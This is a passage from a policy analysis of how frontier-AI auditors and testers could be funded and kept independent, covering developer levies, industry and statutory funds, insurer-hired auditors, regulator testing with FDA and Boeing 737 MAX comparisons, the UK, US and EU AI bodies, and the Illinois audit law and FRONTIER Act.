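If these contributions were calculated from total capital spending, even the lowest would exceed the top of the original range. But the rule covers only spending on general-purpose AI, while a company's total can also include warehouses and the servers that run ordinary websites for cloud customers. The original range has the same weakness, because it also seems to be based on total capital spending.

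Companies publish their total capital spending in audited accounts, but not the part that goes to general-purpose AI. The same data centre may train a model and serve unrelated customers at different times of day. A company could lower its contribution by classifying more of its data-centre spending as ordinary cloud computing, so somebody would have to audit the spending on which the levy is based as well as the models.

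Renting computing power causes a bigger problem, because the capital spending appears in the cloud company's accounts, while the developer records much of its rent as a running cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models largely on computing power rented from cloud companies. A developer that rented $20 billion of computing power a year and built nothing itself could owe nothing, while the cloud company would owe $10 million for a model it did not develop. Charging developers for all the computing power they use to develop AI, owned or rented, would fix this. The fund would then have to exempt what cloud companies spend on capacity for those developers, to avoid charging for the same chips twice.

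A levy could also be based on computing power. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the run's "effective compute", which is the amount of computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee would treat developers that own their hardware and those that rent it alike, and it would rise with the scale of the model. However, the regulator would need a reliable way to measure each run.

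A fixed percentage also has no link to what assessments cost. The $370 million in the table is slightly more than the PCAOB's budget for 2026, and there may not be enough qualified assessors to spend it well. If investment in data centres collapsed, the fund would shrink just when developers under financial pressure might be cutting their own safety work. Both problems could be avoided by estimating the cost first, as the Commission does, and using spending only to divide that cost among developers.

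### Industry-run and statutory funds

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to start the AI Assessment Fund and provide its first money. An independent non-profit would then run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, initially managed by the non-profit Meridian Institute, is a precedent. The AI Assessment Fund would set entry requirements for assessors, approve testing methods and rotate assessors after a set period with one company. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference.

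An industry fund can start without a law, and its managers can change the testing methods as the technology changes. But companies don't have to join or stay. If the four companies in the table contributed according to their total spending and the largest left, the fund would lose 30% of its income. Managers who feared that could avoid sending that company the strictest assessors. The fund would then face the pressure that a client normally puts on its auditor. Leaving a fund attracts more attention than changing auditors, which gives some protection, though perhaps not much if several companies leave together.

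Assessors' access is also a weak point of voluntary funds. Koivula and Tlaie call for sanctions against companies that retaliate against an assessor, but such a fund can do little except publish a complaint or expel the member, which would then no longer have to undergo assessments or pay into the fund.

A statutory fund could charge every developer that met the legal threshold, demand access to models and fine those that refused. The supervisory fee suggests that payments would continue during a dispute. The disadvantages are the time needed to pass a law, years of litigation over details, and political influence over the budget. Lawmakers could reduce that influence by fixing the formula for several years at a time and requiring the fund to publish any funding request the government rejected.

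An industry fund could still be a useful trial because it would produce figures on how long assessments take and what they cost, which a government would need to estimate a levy. The companies could make the fund more credible by signing contracts to contribute for, say, five years, regardless of what the assessors found.

### When the insurer hires the auditor

A fund's managers lose no money if an assessor misses a fault. An insurer does, because it has to pay the claim.

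The idea comes from industrial safety. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. Combining inspection with insurance made sense because trained inspectors could find faults before they caused explosions, which reduced the claims the association had to pay.

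Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, applied the idea to financial audits in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Under Ronen's plan for financial statement insurance, a company would buy a policy that compensated investors for losses caused by errors in its accounts. The insurer would review the company and offer a level of cover and a price. Once shareholders had approved the terms, the company would publish them, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The cover would take effect only if the auditor gave a clean opinion.

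Publishing the insurance terms would make the insurer's private judgement public. Investors would be wary of a company that paid a high premium for little cover, so companies would have a reason to welcome a strict auditor who could bring the premium down. But financial statement insurance remains a proposal, so there is no evidence of how insurers would choose auditors in practice.

A similar proposal for AI appeared in 2026 in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI. The article criticises plans to let private verification organisations certify the developers that select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers could lose their own capital if they assessed the risks badly.

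Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists several ways insurers can influence a client. They can require it to meet safety standards before it gets cover, charge lower premiums for safer practices, audit and continuously monitor it, and refuse claims after gross negligence. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but completed the research before joining it.

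Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance probably won't work without liability law, since an insurer pays only when its client owes damages. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may also find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to make the client safer. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could have become evidence of negligence. Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to disclose incidents.

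An insurer would also have little reason to pay an auditor to look for harms that are unlikely to lead to claims. Systemic risks such as damage to public debate are one example, because nobody can easily sue over them.

### How strong the insurer's incentive is

An insurer gains from a more thorough inspection when:

**extra cost of the inspection < reduction in the chance of a loss × the part of the loss the insurer pays**

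Suppose a thorough inspection costs €2 million a year more than a superficial one and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If a disaster would leave the developer owing €1 billion and the policy covers all of it, the thorough inspection saves the insurer an average of €5 million a year in claims, which is more than the extra cost. If the policy covers only the first €200 million, the average saving falls to €1 million a year and the superficial inspection is more profitable for the insurer.

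The insurer's calculation stays the same if the disaster would cause €50 billion of damage, because it still pays at most €200 million. But the thorough inspection would then be worth €250 million a year to society. A law that makes insurance compulsory therefore has to set a high minimum for cover, or the insurer will take only a small part of the risk into account.

When losses are rare, an insurer's incentive to pay for thorough inspections also weakens over time. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. An insurer that paid only for superficial inspections would save €20 million in that time and look better run than its competitors. Managers whose bonuses depend on yearly profits may be tempted to do this.

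The developer usually still chooses the insurer. It can get several quotes and take the cheapest policy with the fewest conditions, which may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. This resembles opinion shopping, although an insurer that is too lenient risks its own money.

### Losses larger than the insurer's capital

An insurer can pay out only what it has, plus any cover it has bought from other insurers. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion in the United States alone. Some of the AI disasters that experts warn about, such as an engineered pandemic, could bankrupt any insurer. Once a loss is large enough to do that, any further loss costs the insurer nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent the further loss.

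After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. The US government had to step in because lenders often insisted on that cover. Trout suggests a similar state guarantee for AI losses above a set level, with insurers paying for everything below it. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, works similarly. Trout acknowledges that a badly designed guarantee would subsidise risk-taking, but Trout's 2024 proposal would at least charge developers for the guarantee through the fee on training runs.

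Investors could provide more capital through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which a separate legal entity holds the investors' money while the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money. The bonds would increase the amount available for victims, but an investor with a small share of a bond would have little reason to pay for an inspection.

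### Scarce data and exclusions

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims, which hardly exist for disasters caused by frontier AI. Trout replies that every new risk starts without a record, and that insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

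This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't price a risk without data. But reactors changed slowly, while AI developers replace their models within months, so a test result may soon be out of date. Trout accepts that this is the more serious difficulty and points to cyber insurers, who have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* draws a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance. That market took about 20 years to mature and, in CSIS's view, insurers never found a way to verify clients' security well enough to make them safer. Insurers of businesses that use AI now face the same problem because they can't see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards exist.

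An insurer that can't judge a client's precautions can still base the premium on the client's size and activity. Trout argues that this would discourage excessive risk, because growth would raise the premium. That may be true, but a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one of equal size and activity, and the insurer would have no use for a detailed audit.

Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, said the industry sees the technology as too much of a "black box". Those requests concern ordinary business policies, but Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also can't buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face.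 If a law required cover that nobody would sell, either developers would have to stop work or the government would have to waive the requirement.

### Insurers that the developers own

A developer that can't find an insurer may create a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If a compulsory-insurance law accepted captives, the developer's own subsidiary could choose and pay the auditor, which would amount to a firm-pays audit. To prevent this, the law would have to require an insurer that the developer did not control.

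Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by all its policyholders, like the German boiler association. Developers would insure one another, so each would lose money if another caused a disaster and would have a reason to demand strict inspections of its competitors. No single company would control the board. According to a post from the University of Oxford (2025), a law making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes would have a similar result. The post also notes that many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals. However, members could agree to lenient inspections, particularly if they all wanted to release new models quickly.

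Trout suggests that if developers did not form a mutual, a government could require insurers to cover them through a joint-underwriting company, which pools risks that no insurer would take alone. Part of the American nuclear industry already gets its cover this way. If such a company also hired the auditors, it would work much like a statutory pooled fund, except that it would have to pay claims when an auditor missed something.

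## Testing by the regulator itself

A regulator can also examine companies with its own staff instead of having an auditor hired. Public employees have no contract with the company to renew, and they earn the same salary whether the company passes or fails. In the earlier model, the future profit an auditor loses by writing a critical report (C) is therefore zero.

A regulator that does its own testing faces other pressures. Ministers and legislators can cut the testing budget or replace the agency's head. Companies can offer testers better-paid jobs. Unless the law gives testers a right of access, the company also decides how much they see. A company can't easily get an official removed over one report, but an industry that dislikes many of the agency's reports can lobby to weaken it. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous product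 but may never notice when they delay a good one.

### Drug reviewers funded by drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Companies run the clinical trials, and FDA staff examine the data and inspect some trial sites. In the late 1980s the agency had too few reviewers, and approval commonly took more than two years. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charges companies fees that go mainly toward reviewing drugs.

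In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged about $4.3 million for a drug application with clinical data. The company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take the application to another American regulator. By law, the FDA can collect these fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set level, so Congress can't simply replace that funding with industry money.

But in return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet deadlines, such as acting on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The Act expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates the next set of goals with the industry before each renewal. By 2018, fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020). The industry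 as a whole therefore has some leverage over the FDA, even though no single company can stop paying because it dislikes a decision.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office. The same report shows that safety problems led companies to withdraw six of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the Act (3.1%) and nine of the 259 approved in the eight years after it (3.5%). With so few withdrawals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

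Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. The loss estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

Deadlines may have made some reviews less careful. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the result is right, the deadlines are more to blame than the source of the money, and a levy on AI developers could pay for testers without letting developers negotiate how quickly the testers must finish.

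Apart from fees and deadlines, a regulator's testers may be drawn by the prospect of a later job in the industry. Bien and Prasad (2016) found that more than half of the FDA cancer and blood drug reviewers who left the agency went on to work for or advise drug companies. This is a reason for a waiting period before testers can join a company they have examined. It does not show that the reviewers had been lenient, since a reputation for rigour may also help an official find a job.

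### Aircraft checks by the manufacturer's employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, but it has long let private individuals do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these people individually. Under rules it adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of them, choose the members from its own employees and pay their salaries. This goes further than having a company pay an outside auditor, because the person who approves the work is on the company's staff.

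The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS relied on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

By November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing responsibility for 79 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, according to a 2020 timeline by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

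The House of Representatives' transportation committee examined the conflict of interest more directly in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a Boeing flight simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees representing the FAA reported undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

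Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. The FAA could not have certified large aircraft without the manufacturers' engineers, who often knew the technology best. The House committee also found cases of FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected, so public employment did not fully protect the officials' judgement either.

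In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer wants to appoint to its unit and forbids the company from interfering with their work.

The FDA and the FAA both depend on the companies they regulate. Drug companies pay most of the FDA reviewers' salaries, but the reviewers work for the agency and can read the trial data themselves. Boeing paid the people who did most of the checking, and the FAA's own staff had too little information to notice what those people had left out. This suggests that who employs the examiner and what the regulator can see matter more than whether the money comes from the industry. But these are only two cases, and drugs and aircraft differ in many other ways.

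### When officials should do the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general rule by comparing nine audit regimes. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

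Their first test is how critical an audit is. An audit is critical if the risks are poorly understood, if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if claims are expensive to verify, and if the auditor must see sensitive information. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should do critical audits. For other audits, efficiency matters more, and private auditors may have the staff and flexibility to handle many similar checks. Public auditing is more practical in a concentrated industry because there are fewer companies to examine.

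Public bodies did much of the auditing in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, which scored high on these criteria, while private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, which scored lower. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should take part directly in tests that cover the most serious risks and require access to a model's internal workings. They suggest that private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's management, most of its security, and its models' results on standard tests.

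The study describes what governments do but does not assess whether it works. Some of its measures are crude, such as using the number of news search results to gauge public concern. A regulator's formal role can also be misleading. Aviation ranks among the regimes with the most public involvement, although Boeing's own employees did most of the approvals on the 737 MAX.

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by dividing the number of public employees who work on audits in each field by that industry's revenue, then multiplying by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024.

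| Field | Public audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | About 30 | 0.2 | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of staff if the risks remain high and the industry concentrated. They call the estimate rough, and the nuclear figure illustrates this because it is scaled up from a team of about 40 to as many as 2,000. The method also assumes that work grows with revenue, so at $100 billion of revenue the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 staff even if the number of companies and models stayed the same.

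Estimating staff from the work itself is more useful than estimating from revenue. Stein and colleagues also estimated what testing one major model might require within one to three years if the risks were high. Each of four demanding kinds of test, such as attempts by weapons experts to obtain dangerous help, would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the results would occupy another 3 to 20 people for a month. That makes about 43 to 420 person-months per model. If developers released ten such models a year, testing them would take roughly 36 to 350 full-time staff. The range is wide, but it supports the estimate of hundreds.

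### Britain's institute depends on goodwill

The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it depends on ministers for its funding and mandate. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the companies it tests. It has recruited well despite paying less than private employers, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

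The institute has bigger weaknesses than its funding. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included a new biosecurity laboratory, which will receive up to £200 million in AI model credits and other support from partners including OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits do not go to the institute, but a government that wants such help from developers has another reason to avoid offending them.

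The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make developers share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had examined them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

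The US government then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A model can be released in that time, so even a short interruption can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing.

A British law could require access, but it might not have settled this dispute. The developers were following a request from their own government, and they may worry less about a foreign regulator's fine than about losing Washington's approval. A country that tests models built elsewhere may need both a law and an agreement with the developers' home government.

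### America's centre has little money or independence

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an experienced specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

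The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and dismissed one within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees will alter or suppress findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

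Both could happen. But if a tester doesn't publish, the public can't tell whether someone has softened its conclusions. This is a more basic problem than the disclaimers in platform audits, which at least showed readers where the auditor had reached no conclusion.

American testing is voluntary too. The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, though Congress would still decide its budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers may prefer one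 competent federal tester to many separate demands, so industry support for a public tester is not necessarily a sign of capture.

### Europe has the power but few people

The European Commission's AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose AI models and access to them, require developers to reduce risks, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

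Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

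The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they must be independent of AI developers. The developer neither chooses nor pays these experts, so this part of Article 92 is a form of assignment. The Commission could use it to bring in specialists who would not accept a permanent government job, but it needs enough knowledgeable staff to brief them and judge their work. The Act does not require regular evaluations of every model, so this power is closer to the Commission's right to appoint auditors under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act than to a yearly audit.

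The unit that enforces these rules is short of staff. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for those working on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people, roughly four times as many, to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

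The EU AI Office had struggled to fill senior posts, including the head of its safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Platforms pay a yearly supervisory fee, but the AI Act has no similar charge for model developers, so the Office competes for money with the rest of the EU budget. A levy would make its income more secure, but the Office would still have to persuade specialists to work for a public salary.

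### Private auditors and public rechecks

Private auditors could do the routine testing while the regulator's staff repeats a sample of it, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. This would take fewer public staff than having the regulator test everything itself.

The size of the sample depends on how easily a recheck exposes a false report and how much the auditor then loses. Let q be the chance that officials repeat a particular test, and d the chance that the repeat reveals a false result. The chance of exposure is then q × d, and honesty is the more profitable choice when:

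**q > C / (L × d)**

In the earlier example, a critical report costs the auditor €0.8 million (C) and exposure costs it €20 million (L). If rechecks reveal half of all false results, officials need to repeat more than 8% of tests to deter false reporting. If exposure costs only €4 million, they need to repeat more than 40%, and sampling saves much less work.

Officials should choose which tests to repeat only after the auditor has filed its results, so that the auditor can't do careful work on those tests and neglect the rest. The developer must also keep the exact version of the model that the auditor examined.

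Rechecks work best on repeatable tests, so rechecking a sample fits the division of work that Stein and colleagues propose, except for tests that could reveal how to misuse a dangerous model. Their proposal has public bodies take part directly in those tests, and checking only a sample of them would leave too much to private auditors.

The FAA's experience shows how this arrangement can deteriorate. Each time an agency delegates a task, its staff get less practice at it, and eventually they may not know which results to question. Stein and colleagues advise AI institutes to carry out some audits themselves to build expertise. In several industries they studied, public bodies first learned through direct access to companies' information, and private auditors took over more of the work once standards existed. AI testing is still at that early stage, which is a reason to begin with more public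 testing and reduce it later.

The British and American bodies could not run such a scheme reliably today, because a developer could refuse the recheck. The AI Office could order access where Article 92's conditions are met. It has about 40 people, so it would probably have to start with a few tests at each developer and hire outside experts for the rest.

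## What frontier AI laws and bills say about choosing and paying auditors

American lawmakers have begun to require private audits of frontier developers, and they let the developers choose and pay the auditors. Illinois passed the first such law in 2026. A bill in Congress would give the largest developers a second auditor, which would need a government licence.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Senate Bill 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit.

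The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to check whether they have met the Act's main safety duties. These duties include publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", the developer's own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publishing a report on each new model. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

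Under the Act, the developer pays for the audit, but neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The ban on financial interests clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in its client. It is less clear whether an auditor may also sell the client consulting, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's 12-month ban on related services. The ban can't cover an auditor's hope of being hired again the next year, because then no auditor could audit the same developer twice.

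The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but it needs neither a licence nor state approval. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), few candidates are likely to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

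The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act entitles them only to the redacted version, so the developer decides first what the state learns. Platforms have less control under the Digital Services Act, which lets them remove confidential information only from the public version.

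The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid it to take notes or remove copies. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But without copies of the evidence, an auditor would struggle to defend a critical finding later, and an inspector would have little to examine.

Illinois has no such inspector. Developers, but not auditors, can be fined under the Act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nothing limits how long an auditor can serve or stops the developer from replacing it after a critical report. Large developers must share the cost of administering the Act through a levy. The state could perhaps use that money to check audits, but the Act does not require it to.

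### The two auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines two classes of developer by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must hire a compliance auditor every year, on almost the same terms as in Illinois. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent, must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

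The audit requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $30 billion on research but had almost no revenue would need neither auditor, however dangerous its models, unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue.

The compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough, including for models used only internally. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the compliance audit and fail the IVO's review. The bill also directs the government to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder to pass an audit by promising very little.

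An IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It would have to estimate, for example, how much a model might speed up medical research and compare that with the chance that the model helps someone build a weapon. This standard is at least as vague as the Digital Services Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. A sympathetic IVO could approve almost any model by assuming large enough benefits.

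Platform auditors have often let the platform decide what unclear terms mean. The bill gives that task to the IVO, which must submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence. This is an improvement, but the developer could still compare the approved plans and hire the IVO whose tests it expected to pass most easily.

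The table compares the three kinds of auditor.

| Question | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Who pays it? | Developer | Developer | Presumably the developer; the bill sets no rules on the fee |
| Which conflicts are barred? | Financial interests in each other; fees that depend on the result | The same | Left to regulations, which must ensure independence from the AI industry |
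| Who sees the report first? | Developer | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary at the same time |
| Who can dismiss it? | Developer | Developer | Developer; the Under Secretary can also revoke its licence |
| Who checks its work? | No regular inspector | No regular inspector | Under Secretary |

The bill's ban on result-dependent fees covers compliance auditors but not IVOs. The Under Secretary could extend the ban to IVOs by regulation. The regulations would also have to explain how an IVO paid by AI developers can show that it is independent of the AI industry, as the bill requires.

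The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers in this area, including audit duties. It would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would then not have to be audited, because it meets the Illinois threshold but not the federal one. States also could not add their own protections for auditors.

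### How the government would oversee IVOs

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay bad news or present it in its own way first. But the bill has no rule on drafts, so a developer could still press for changes before the IVO submitted the final report.

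The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any faults. Within another seven days, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate, and the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. Under this procedure, X's auditor would have had to comment within weeks on X's refusal to act on the negative finding about its risk assessments, which would have made the refusal harder to leave unresolved.

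If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must say so in a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and longer under a final one.

These powers make the IVO's work more useful, but they also give the developer far more reason to want a lenient one. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from one model would lose $4.5 billion in sales during a 45-day suspension, far more than any plausible audit fee. A platform's auditor has no comparable power.

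The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, to see whether the developer had corrected a fault, or to examine a significant change in risk. The wording seems to let the Under Secretary order an assessment from a licensed IVO that the developer did not hire, which would amount to a backcheck. But the U.S. House bill does not set a minimum number of these checks or say who would pay for them. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who knew the odds of a backcheck, an IVO would have to guess how often the Under Secretary would use this power.

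The main penalty for an IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, failed to keep up with the technology or broke its other duties under the bill. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out not to meet the bill's standard for reducing catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

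That exception gives an IVO a good reason to report faults, because a written warning protects its business. It may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The requirement to recommend a remedy should limit this, because each warning would take some work.

An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit important facts in its reports, but the bill's own fines for audit violations, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers. Unless the regulations add smaller penalties, the Under Secretary has few options between warning an IVO and taking away its licence. A regulator may hesitate to use so severe a penalty for ordinary carelessness.

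Finally, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, judge how independent they were from the AI industry and recommend changes to the law. These reports could reveal, for example, that one IVO earned most of its income from a single developer, but Congress would still have to act on them.

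### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct resulted in death or serious physical injury. Nobody could sue it for carelessness or for property damage, however large.

Victims would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case, even though those documents would probably contain any proof of deliberate misconduct. An IVO that had followed its legal duties and the government's guidelines would automatically avoid liability.

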